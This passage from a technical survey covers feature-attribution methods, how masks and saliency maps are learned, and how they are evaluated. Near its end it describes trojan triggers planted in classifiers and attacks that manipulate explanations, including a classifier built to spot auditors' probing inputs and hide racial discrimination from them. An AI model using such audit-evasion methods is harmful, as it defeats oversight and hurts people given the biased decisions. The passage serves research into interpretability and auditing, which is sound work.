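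On 500 ImageNet photographs, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much the predicted probability of the correct class fell. With ResNet-101, the average drop was 0.196 for MaRC, 0.197 for Grad-CAM and 0.260 for Fong and Vedaldi's method.

The mask again depended on the choice of output. With the class probability, the mask for one animal covered only the head and tail, the parts that distinguished it from other classes. When most of the weight went to a score that doesn't compare classes, the mask covered all the parts that indicated the animal. MaRC takes about a minute for an image and two to three minutes for a review.

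### Preserving an internal representation

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) extends preservation to vector outputs. Its method, SEAMS, can preserve a class probability, the single vector in which a vision transformer summarises an image, or the vectors for all the image's patches. It adjusts the mask and a budget α together to minimise the squared distance between the chosen output for the masked image and for the original, plus a penalty on α. The program rescales the mask to an average of α and cuts off values above 1, so raising one pixel's value lowers others, and most values end up near 0 or 1. Pixels outside the mask are replaced with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a "distractor", the same photograph after heavy rotation, distortion and recolouring.

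For one photograph of a sundae, changing the target changes which part of the image the mask covers. The network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask that preserves "ice cream" covers part of the white scoop, and the mask that preserves "chocolate sauce" covers the brown drizzle. Each is limited to about 1.5% of the image. Preserving the summary vector required a mask covering 10.5% of the image, including both areas.

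Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods. They kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolating between them. With a vision transformer, the correct class kept a probability of 74.2% under SEAMS, 56.4% under the next-best method and 23.7% under extremal perturbations. These numbers are hard to interpret because the test partly favours methods that spread pixels out, since scattered pixels let the program reconstruct much of the picture. In a control experiment on smaller networks, randomly scattered pixels scored 51.6% with a transformer, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for integrated gradients.

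SEAMS did worse when the researchers removed the most important pixels first. The class probability averaged 39.7% over the removal, compared with 23.2% for the two best methods (lower is better). A likely reason is that images can contain redundant evidence. In a picture of many strawberries, one or a few are enough to preserve the output, so the mask tends to cover only those, and removing them leaves the others in the image.

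A SEAMS mask is sufficient only together with its background. Over ten images, the class probability averaged 0.93 when the pixels outside the mask were blurred, but 0.68 when they were grey. For an image of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34. The blurred surroundings therefore helped preserve the prediction, although the mask doesn't show them.

When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds, the masks for the same network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. Masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33, so random variation in the search can't explain most of the difference. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence, but several regions could each be sufficient for both networks' predictions, and the search could favour a different one for each network.

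The search takes 500 steps and about 49 seconds per image in the main comparison. Cutting it to 50 steps reduced the time to 5 seconds and, on a subset of 100 images, raised the probability kept by the top 10% of pixels from 73.1% to 79.6%. A longer search makes the mask sparser and leaves more pixels tied near zero, so always keeping 10% of the image requires choosing among them.

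## 2017 to 2021: Networks trained to predict masks

At 49 seconds per image, SEAMS would need about four weeks to explain the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and explaining one image would not speed up the next. An amortised explainer does the slow work in advance by training a network on many inputs. The network then outputs a mask for a new input in a single pass.

Training a network to predict masks can also reduce overfitting. A search for a mask on one image can exploit any quirk of the classifier on that image, as happened with the swirls on the rim of Fong and Vedaldi's cup. A masking network uses the same weights for every image, so it cannot easily learn a trick that works on only one.

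### A masking network for images

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, made both arguments. They noted that searching image by image usually takes more than 100 steps and needs a large penalty on rough masks, which makes the masks blurry. Their network minimises

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·AV(m) − log f(kept) + λ₃·f(rest)^λ₄.

TV is the mask's roughness and AV its average value. "Kept" is the image with everything outside the mask replaced, and "rest" is the image with everything inside it replaced. The objective combines preservation and deletion. In a picture of several seals, a preserving mask needed only parts of one seal's face to keep the classifier over 90% confident, while a deletion mask had to cover far more. The exponent λ₄ is 0.3, which makes the penalty steepest near zero, so training keeps pushing down a probability that is already low.

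The network receives an image and the name of a class. When training always supplied the correct class, the network ignored the name and masked the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, penalised only the mask's area, so the best output was an empty mask. They also replaced the removed pixels with either a blurred copy of the image or a noisy colour, chosen at random, to stop the network from adapting to either.

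After training on 250,000 images, the masking network produced over 100 masks per second. Boxes drawn around its masks for GoogLeNet missed the object in 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box in the centre. These results are better evidence that the masks are plausible than that they are faithful to the classifier. Half of the masking network was a ResNet-50 that had already learned to recognise ImageNet objects, so it might outline an object even if the classifier relied on something else. The masks depended somewhat on the classifier, since those for AlexNet, a weaker network, were larger.

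### L2X and INVASE

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, proposed L2X, which selects k features for each input. It aims to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the output. Computing this exactly would require the distribution of the output given every possible subset of k features. L2X instead trains two networks together. A selector chooses a set S, and a predictor q guesses the model's output Y from the selected features, with the others set to zero. Both maximise

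E[log q(Y | x_S)].

Apart from a constant, this is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact when q gives the correct probabilities. According to Covert and colleagues, the information-theoretic interpretation also requires the original model to give the true label probabilities.

L2X selected ten words from each film review, and the reviews averaged 231 words. When Chen and colleagues masked all the other words, the original classifier gave the same label as it had for the full review in over 90% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. For images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping four of 49 patches preserved 95.8% of the classifications.

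INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, lets the number of features vary. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write its objective as

E[log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|],

where |S| is the number of features selected and λ is the price of each.

### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

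Gradient descent cannot train a hard mask directly. A tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves every decision to keep or remove a feature unchanged, so the derivative is zero. The selector can instead output probabilities, and training can improve the average result over random masks drawn from them. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, but there are too many masks to compute it exactly.

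The score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, draws a mask and multiplies the model's output under that mask by the derivative of the log-probability of drawing it. Suppose a selector for the toy model always keeps "dreadful" and "awful" and keeps the milder complaint with probability p = ½. The output is 1.5 with the complaint and 1 without it, so the correct derivative of the average output with respect to p is 0.5. The estimator gives 1.5 × 2 = 3 if the mask keeps the complaint and 1 × (−2) = −2 if it does not, so the estimates average 0.5 but each is far off. Subtracting 1.25 from the output first makes both estimates exactly 0.5. In real networks, subtracting a well-chosen value reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. INVASE subtracts the log-probability that another network assigns to the label when given every feature.

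L2X makes the choice itself smooth. One way to pick a feature with probabilities p₁, …, p_d is to add random noise Gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log pᵢ and take the largest sum. The Concrete relaxation, also called Gumbel-softmax, replaces this choice with weights

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

If three sums are 1, 0.8 and 0, a temperature τ of 1 gives weights of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. At τ = 0.1, which L2X uses, the weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. L2X draws k sets of weights and keeps each feature's largest weight across the sets. After training, it drops the noise and selects the k features with the highest scores.

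Concrete weights are never exactly zero, so a little information about every removed feature can reach the predictor. The Hard Concrete distribution fixes this by stretching the relaxed values to a slightly wider range than 0 to 1, then clipping them to between 0 and 1. A mask value can then be exactly 0, and the probability that it is 0 still has a useful derivative.

### DiffMask

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, used Hard Concrete masks in DiffMask, a method for language models. Its selector is a small probe that reads the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. To explain an input up to layer ℓ, DiffMask does the following:

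1. Run the model and record its hidden states.
2. At each layer up to ℓ, a classifier with one hidden layer reads the states so far and votes to keep or drop each token. A single vote to drop a token is enough, so zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ · … · vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.
3. Replace the vectors of dropped tokens with a baseline b.
4. Rerun the model on the masked input and compare the new output ŷ with the original output y.

Training adjusts the probe and the baseline, but not the model. De Cao and colleagues learn the baseline because a vector of zeros may carry meaning for the model. The aim is to keep as few tokens as possible while the divergence D between the two outputs stays below a limit m. They turn this into

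max over λ, min over probe and b: Σ [number kept + λ(D(y‖ŷ) − m)],

where the sum runs over the training inputs. This is a Lagrangian. The multiplier λ rises while the outputs differ by more than m, which makes further changes more expensive, and falls when they differ by less. The user therefore sets a limit on the change in output instead of a price per token. Since one λ serves the whole dataset, training enforces the limit on average, not for each input. A token's final score is the probability that its mask is not zero.

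### Hindsight bias

A model may use a token even if removing it wouldn't change the prediction. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of assuming that a removable token was unused, and demonstrate it with a counting task. A network reads a sequence of digits and decides whether it contains, say, more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, an exact search for the mask that keeps the fewest digits without changing the answer leaves a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives yes. But the network is over 99% accurate, so it must have counted both digits.

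DiffMask avoids this by restricting what the probe can read. At the embedding layer, each digit's vector does not encode which digits the question asks about, so the probe keeps everything. The next layer combines each digit with the question, so the probe can drop all digits except 8s and 1s. It cannot yet drop the 1s because the network has not counted.

De Cao and colleagues used the network's design to work out the correct scores for the hidden states after this second layer. The states of digits in the question formed a separate cluster from the rest, and only the next part of the network could count, so they concluded that all states for 8s and 1s should share the credit equally. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69, to measure how far each method's scores were from this answer.

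| Method | Divergence from the correct scores |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Schulz and colleagues' noise masks | 0.18 |
| A similar noise method by Guan and others | 0.24 |
| Exact search for the smallest mask | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |

The task suits DiffMask because each state clearly shows whether its digit matters. In a larger model, a small probe may miss such information or find information that the model does not use.

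In a separate test of the optimisation alone, De Cao and colleagues fitted a mask to each short film-review sentence, without a probe, and compared it with the result of an exact search. Hard Concrete masks were optimal for 33% of sentences and REINFORCE masks for 9%, although both kept about a third of the words. Without the probe, however, DiffMask has the same hindsight bias as exact search. Given a passage about where two American football teams practised, both discarded the question and kept little more than the answer. With the probe, DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the other place names that could have been answers. It could drop the name of a hotel that was not the answer only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

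DiffMask can mask hidden states instead of input tokens. The probe reads the states at one layer, replaces some of them with a baseline learned for that layer, and recomputes the layers above. In a BERT model that classifies sentiment, the markers at the start and end of a sentence were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important. BERT appears to collect information about the sentence there. Masking 67.6% of hidden states did not lower the model's F1 score, which went from 37.9% to 38.9%.

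### Answers encoded in the choice of mask

Jethani and colleagues changed how researchers viewed methods that train a selector and predictor together by showing that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. They trained L2X to select one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position, rather than its brightness, reveals this much about the digit. The selector sees the whole image, so it can classify the digit and choose a position that stands for it, such as one corner for every 7, and the predictor learns which digit each position stands for. Similarly, a selector for film reviews could highlight "the" in every negative review and nothing in positive ones.

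They proved that the training objective rewards this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on selected features selects at most one feature. Masks can also encode uncertain predictions. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 possible masks with at most two pixels, and each could stand for a different set of class probabilities.

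A second proof concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin is a protein that indicates heart injury. An abnormal level could make heart imaging relevant, while a normal level could make a chest X-ray relevant. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant scan and pass only that scan to the predictor. The predictor can infer from the choice of scan whether troponin was abnormal, so selecting troponin as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. The explanation therefore omits troponin, even though it affected every case.

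### EVAL-X and REAL-X

EVAL-X, their test for such codes, trains a new predictor on random masks that hide each feature with probability ½. These masks are independent of the input, so the predictor cannot learn to infer a label from them. With ideal training, it gives the true probability of each label given any subset of features. REAL-X uses a predictor trained this way to train a selector, so the two networks cannot develop a code together. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

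| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On three artificial datasets in which one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X and INVASE did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next-best method's was 2.29. The radiologists' rankings measure plausibility, while the artificial datasets are better evidence about faithfulness because their relevant features are known.

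EVAL-X has to learn to predict from every subset of features by training on random masks, which is difficult. Jethani and colleagues checked it on the artificial data against 2,048 separately trained models, one for each subset of 11 features, and the results were close. But with 784 pixels, a random mask almost always keeps between 340 and 450 of them, so EVAL-X is practically never trained on a one-pixel image. Its 11.4% for L2X is therefore a poor measure of how much a single pixel reveals, although a code remains the only plausible explanation for the 96.0%.

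In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) identified another weakness of REAL-X, that it fills every removed feature with zero. They showed that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all fit the same statistical model and differ mainly in how they select features, fill in removed ones and train, so they could change the fill-in method alone. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a piece of clothing, and the task was to name the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, filling in the rest with varied, realistic values led to fewer such mistakes than filling them with zeros, as REAL-X does.

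The risk of encoding extends beyond masks. FastSHAP, also from 2021, trains a network to output Shapley values in one pass. Other networks could output the coefficients of a LIME-style linear model, and Jethani and colleagues warn that these coefficients could also encode the answer.

### When does a selection leak?

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) formally defined leakage in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. A selector leaks if its choice of features reveals something about the label or the hidden features that the values of the chosen features don't. They proved that a selector avoids leakage exactly when the probability of choosing a set depends only on the values of the features in it.

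A test of existing methods used ten binary features and calculated the best trade-off between error and number of features that a selector can achieve without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data, all beat this limit, so they must have leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

REAL-X leaks even though its predictor never learns a code. For example, let the label be x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best guess for a predictor that sees neither feature is 1. The selector sees both, so it can hide them when the sum is 1 and show them otherwise. Every prediction is then correct, even though half the features are hidden on average. Without leakage, a selector could not hide any features and still always be right. EVAL-X would not detect this, because it would make the same predictions.

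Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. Each choice depends only on the values already revealed, and the method never hides a feature once it is revealed. This guarantees no leakage, but SUWR must make its first choice before seeing any values, so that choice follows the same probabilities for every input. Revealing a large image in small steps is also slow.

Their definition is stricter than some uses require. Suppose a selector for the toy model highlights "dreadful" when it is present and "awful" only when "dreadful" is absent. Highlighting "awful" then reveals that "dreadful" is absent, which counts as leakage. But "awful" is sufficient for that part of the output, so the highlight is still a correct preserving mask. Leakage matters most when a user assumes the highlighted features are all the information behind a prediction.

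### Neural Explanation Masks

Neural Explanation Masks, introduced in 2024, freeze the classifier and train only a masking network that reads the classifier's intermediate layers. The classifier therefore cannot learn a code, but it has to classify masked images unlike those it was trained on. Jethani and colleagues raised the same objection to Dabkowski and Gal's method. The earlier versions also needed a weight to balance accuracy against mask size, and they did not reliably rank the pixels within a mask.

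*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presented Ra-NEM, which ranks pixels by importance. It is trained directly to do well on the insertion curve, a common test of scores that tracks the classifier's output as pixels are added in order of importance. The area under this curve is the average output over all numbers of pixels k, so training can draw k at random, keep the k highest-ranked pixels and increase the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. The deletion curve, which tracks the output as pixels are removed, leads to the same kind of objective.

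L2X's k separate draws would be too slow for thousands of pixels, so Ra-NEM adds Gumbel noise to every score once, sorts the results and keeps the top k. The classifier receives a hard mask, while the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth one. Ra-NEM randomly replaces removed pixels with black, blur or noise. Training on 10,000 images took 12 to 16 minutes, depending on the classifier.

Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, scoring each method by the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve. RISE, one of the nine, computes each pixel's score from the classifier's outputs on many randomly masked copies of the image.

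| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (an earlier Neural Explanation Mask) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM was about 3,000 times as fast as RISE and twice as fast as the plain gradient. It came fifth on VGG16, possibly because its prediction is never checked against the classifier's output on the image being explained, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area. The comparison also favours Ra-NEM because it was trained to do well on the quantity being measured. Its lead also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.199 when they became black, but by only 0.063 when they were blurred.

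A single ranking can be best for every k only if the best set of k pixels is always part of the best set of k + 1. This condition fails, for example, if one region alone raises the output to 0.6, while two others have no effect separately but together raise it to 1. Møller and colleagues consider the condition unrealistic for many models. When it fails, Ra-NEM finds a compromise between different values of k. Its scores only rank the pixels, so a pixel with twice another's score does not necessarily matter twice as much.

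## 2018 to 2022: Experiments that tested the scores

Training a network to do well on the insertion curve, as Ra-NEM does, helps only if a better curve means a more faithful ranking. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested both the scores and the methods used to evaluate them. Nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary photograph, so each experiment relies on a property that faithful scores should have. For example, the scores should change when the model changes, and removing high-scoring pixels should harm predictions more than removing others.

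### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) required a map to depend on the model it explains, and tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

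Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU neuron on the backward pass, failed the first test. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such maps are no use for debugging, because a broken model and a working one would produce nearly the same map.

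For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. If they did, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Using absolute values kept the correlation high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so their maps tend to trace the object whatever the weights are.

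Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome also depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a random network's map may outline the digit, and so may the correct map for a trained network, so similarity between the two is not evidence about the method. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map had to look different from a random network's. In one, each image combined a picture from a first group of five classes, such as an espresso, with a picture from a second group, such as a baboon, and the label always came from the first group. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both pictures when it was random. This evidence consists of example maps, so it establishes that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned, but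 not how reliably it does.

The similarity measure is a further problem. Adebayo and colleagues used, among others, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. Apart from a factor for the average values, the index for patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two patches with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 get about 0.5, while two patches of unrelated noise get almost 0. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that when the covariance can't be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected value. Noise therefore gets the best possible result, although it explains nothing, and plain gradients of deep networks are noisy.

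Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, random weights above them cannot make it matter. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their theorem implies that if two groups contain the same number of activations and one group is at least five times as strong as the other, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution to the next neuron at most about 6% of the time. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising one layer remained clearly correlated, because some connections skip the layer and carry the signal past it.

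They concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes: averaging over noisy copies to reduce the effect of noise, and replacing the similarity measure with a check of whether the map becomes more complex when the weights are random. Current work still uses the original test as a supplementary check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and found SSIM values of about 0.45 to 0.56 for variants of LRP. It acknowledges the objections but still treats the variant with the lowest similarity as the most sensitive to the weights.

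The same control has since exposed a weak measure for language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on both trained and randomly weighted models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A larger language model described each feature the autoencoders learned, then used the description to pick out text that activates it. The descriptions scored similarly for random and trained models. This experiment graded descriptions rather than importance scores, but it means that a good description does not by itself show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

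### Insertion and deletion

Removal tests change the input but not the model. *RISE* (2018) proposed the insertion and deletion curves as a pair, partly to avoid relying on human judgements of which pixels should matter.

The two curves can give the best score to opposite rankings, even in the toy film-review model, where x₁ and x₂ are the redundant words and x₃ is the milder complaint.

| Ranking | Output as words are removed | Average (lower is better) | Output as words are added | Average (higher is better) |
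|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 0.875 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.875 |

The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ gets the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. It leaves the duplicate until last, which helps on insertion because one of the two words is enough. This hurts on deletion because the duplicate keeps the output up until the end.

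With photographs, the shape of the map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE does well on insertion. The paper favors deletion because its first steps stay close to a real image, while insertion starts from a black one.

### Remove and retrain

Both curves are open to the objection that the model was not trained on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures had an accuracy of 76.68% on those pictures but only 0.5% on the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%.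 Most of the first model's drop in accuracy therefore came from the pictures being unlike its training data rather than from lost information.

Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each modified dataset, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
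4. Repeat the training five times and average the results. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When they removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative features last, the original model's accuracy soon fell even though the features removed first carried no information. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

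On three datasets of real images, removing the pixels chosen by the best-known methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring without averaging brought only a small improvement.

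ROAR grades a map by what a different, retrained model can learn from the remaining pixels, so this result doesn't prove that gradient maps are no better than guesses. If "dreadful" and "awful" always occurred together, a map could correctly identify "dreadful" as the word a model used, but with that word removed, the retrained model would use "awful" instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limit and recommended looking for sudden drops in accuracy as more features are removed.

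Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape and position of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the grey patch that replaces it shows which side the object was on. The retrained classifier loses no accuracy, and the map scores badly even though it is correct. Jethani and colleagues found the same kind of leak in masking networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the shape of the removed area reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with full images.

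Rong and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the removed area harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together. To test ROAD, Rong and colleagues ranked eight scoring methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two results was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and 0.61 with ROAD's replacement. With ROAD's replacement, retraining the model made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it and takes about 1% of the time needed with retraining.

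However, consistent results aren't necessarily valid. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same size, because scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR result.

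Song and colleagues also prove the point with two random bits, X₁ and X₂, where the label is X₁. A model may rely on either bit, and an accurate map points to the one it uses. If the model relies on X₂, ROAR removes X₂, but the retrained model can still predict the label from X₁, so the accurate map scores poorly. A map that always points to X₁ gets a perfect score, although it is the same for every model. ROAR thus partly measures which pixels predict the label in the data. This also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

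### Removing one patch at a time

The strongest recent removal test avoids both problems by removing the same patches for every method. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet picture into 16 patches. They fine-tuned the classifier with one random patch missing from half of the pictures, so that pictures with a missing patch resembled its training data. They then removed each patch in turn, recorded the drop in the correct class's score, and computed the rank correlation between these drops and the total importance that a method gave each patch. The patches don't depend on the map or the label, so their shape can't reveal the correct class.

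The study tested 23 methods. On a ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method, a version of integrated gradients with a uniform baseline, reached a correlation of only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network designed to add up evidence from small parts of the picture, reached 0.797 with its own built-in map. BagNet-33 was less accurate, however, classifying 68.4% of pictures correctly after fine-tuning, against 76.9% for ResNet-50. Replacing the missing patches with noise or blur instead of a constant hardly changed the ranking of the methods, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96.

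These low numbers don't mean that integrated gradients is mostly wrong, because the test uses the effect of removing one patch at a time as that patch's true importance. Like occlusion, it therefore misses redundant evidence. A method that credits such evidence, as the Shapley value does, would score lower for doing so. Hesse and colleagues accept that their test ignores combinations of patches, and argue that any summary simpler than the model has to leave something out.

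### Planted answers

Researchers can test the scores more directly by setting up the experiment so that they know which feature is decisive. Ribeiro and colleagues' ten-word review classifiers, the digits with a telltale corner, and Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures all work this way. The correct behaviour is certain when the researcher writes the model by hand, as with the toy model, but a model trained on planted data still has to be checked to confirm that it uses the planted feature, for instance by removing that feature.

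Trojans provide a realistic version of this test. A trojan is a hidden rule, planted by tampering with the training data, that makes a classifier give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears in the picture. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the maps of 16 methods with the true position of the trigger. Most methods usually came closer to it than an edge detector, but only occlusion, one of the oldest, consistently beat a blank map.

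The blank map does so well partly because the test measures error as the average absolute difference between the map and the true trigger over all pixels. If the trigger covers 1% of the picture, a blank map has an error of 0.01. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint 0.02 has an error of about 0.02, so it scores worse, even though anyone looking at it would find the trigger. The comparison with the edge detector therefore better shows whether a method can find a trojan.

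*XAI-Units* (2025) extends the toy-model approach with a collection of small models whose mechanisms are known, each paired with data. Like unit tests for software, separate tests cover interactions between features, effects that cancel, and outputs that jump. A failure points to a particular weakness that averaging results over photographs would hide.

Results from planted data may not carry over to real photographs. Hesse and colleagues compared their test, which uses real photographs, with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be deleted one by one. Integrated gradients did best on both, but with a black baseline on the artificial birds and a uniform baseline on the photographs.

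### Manipulated scores

Some scores change even when the model's outputs don't. Suppose a programmer codes an absent word as 1 and a present word as 2, instead of 0 and 1, and adjusts the toy model's biases so that every review gets the same output as before. Gradient × input goes from (0, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0, 1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline goes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5, 1), because zero now represents a review with minus one of each word. Moving the baseline to (1, 1, 1) restores the old integrated gradients scores. Hooker and colleagues cite a test by Kindermans and others for this kind of dependence on factors that don't affect the model's decision.

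*Explanations can be Manipulated and Geometry is to Blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can change a photograph in ways people can't see and turn the map of pixel scores into a picture of the attacker's choice, while the classifier's output stays almost the same. This is possible because a function can have a steep, rapidly changing slope while its value barely changes. For example, f(x) = 0.01·sin(100x) always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope swings from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.03. Smoothing the network's ReLU neurons limits how fast the slope can change, which makes the attack harder.

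*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) changed the model instead of the input. In its scenario, an attacker has a classifier that discriminates by race and must show it to an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the model on many artificial inputs whose combinations of values no real person has. The attacker therefore trains a detector for such inputs and builds a classifier that decides by race when the input looks like a real person and by a harmless feature when it looks artificial. Every real person gets the biased decision, while the auditor's scores mostly describe the rule for artificial inputs.

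Dombrowski's attacker has to tamper with the photograph, so a user who controls the inputs is fairly safe. In Slack's attack, the attacker only needs to supply the model, which is the normal situation in an audit. Drawing the replacement values from realistic cases, as the conditional version of SHAP does, removes the clue that the detector relies on, but it can credit features the model doesn't use. An auditor can also skip the scores and compare the classifier's decisions for real people of different races.

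### Disagreement between methods

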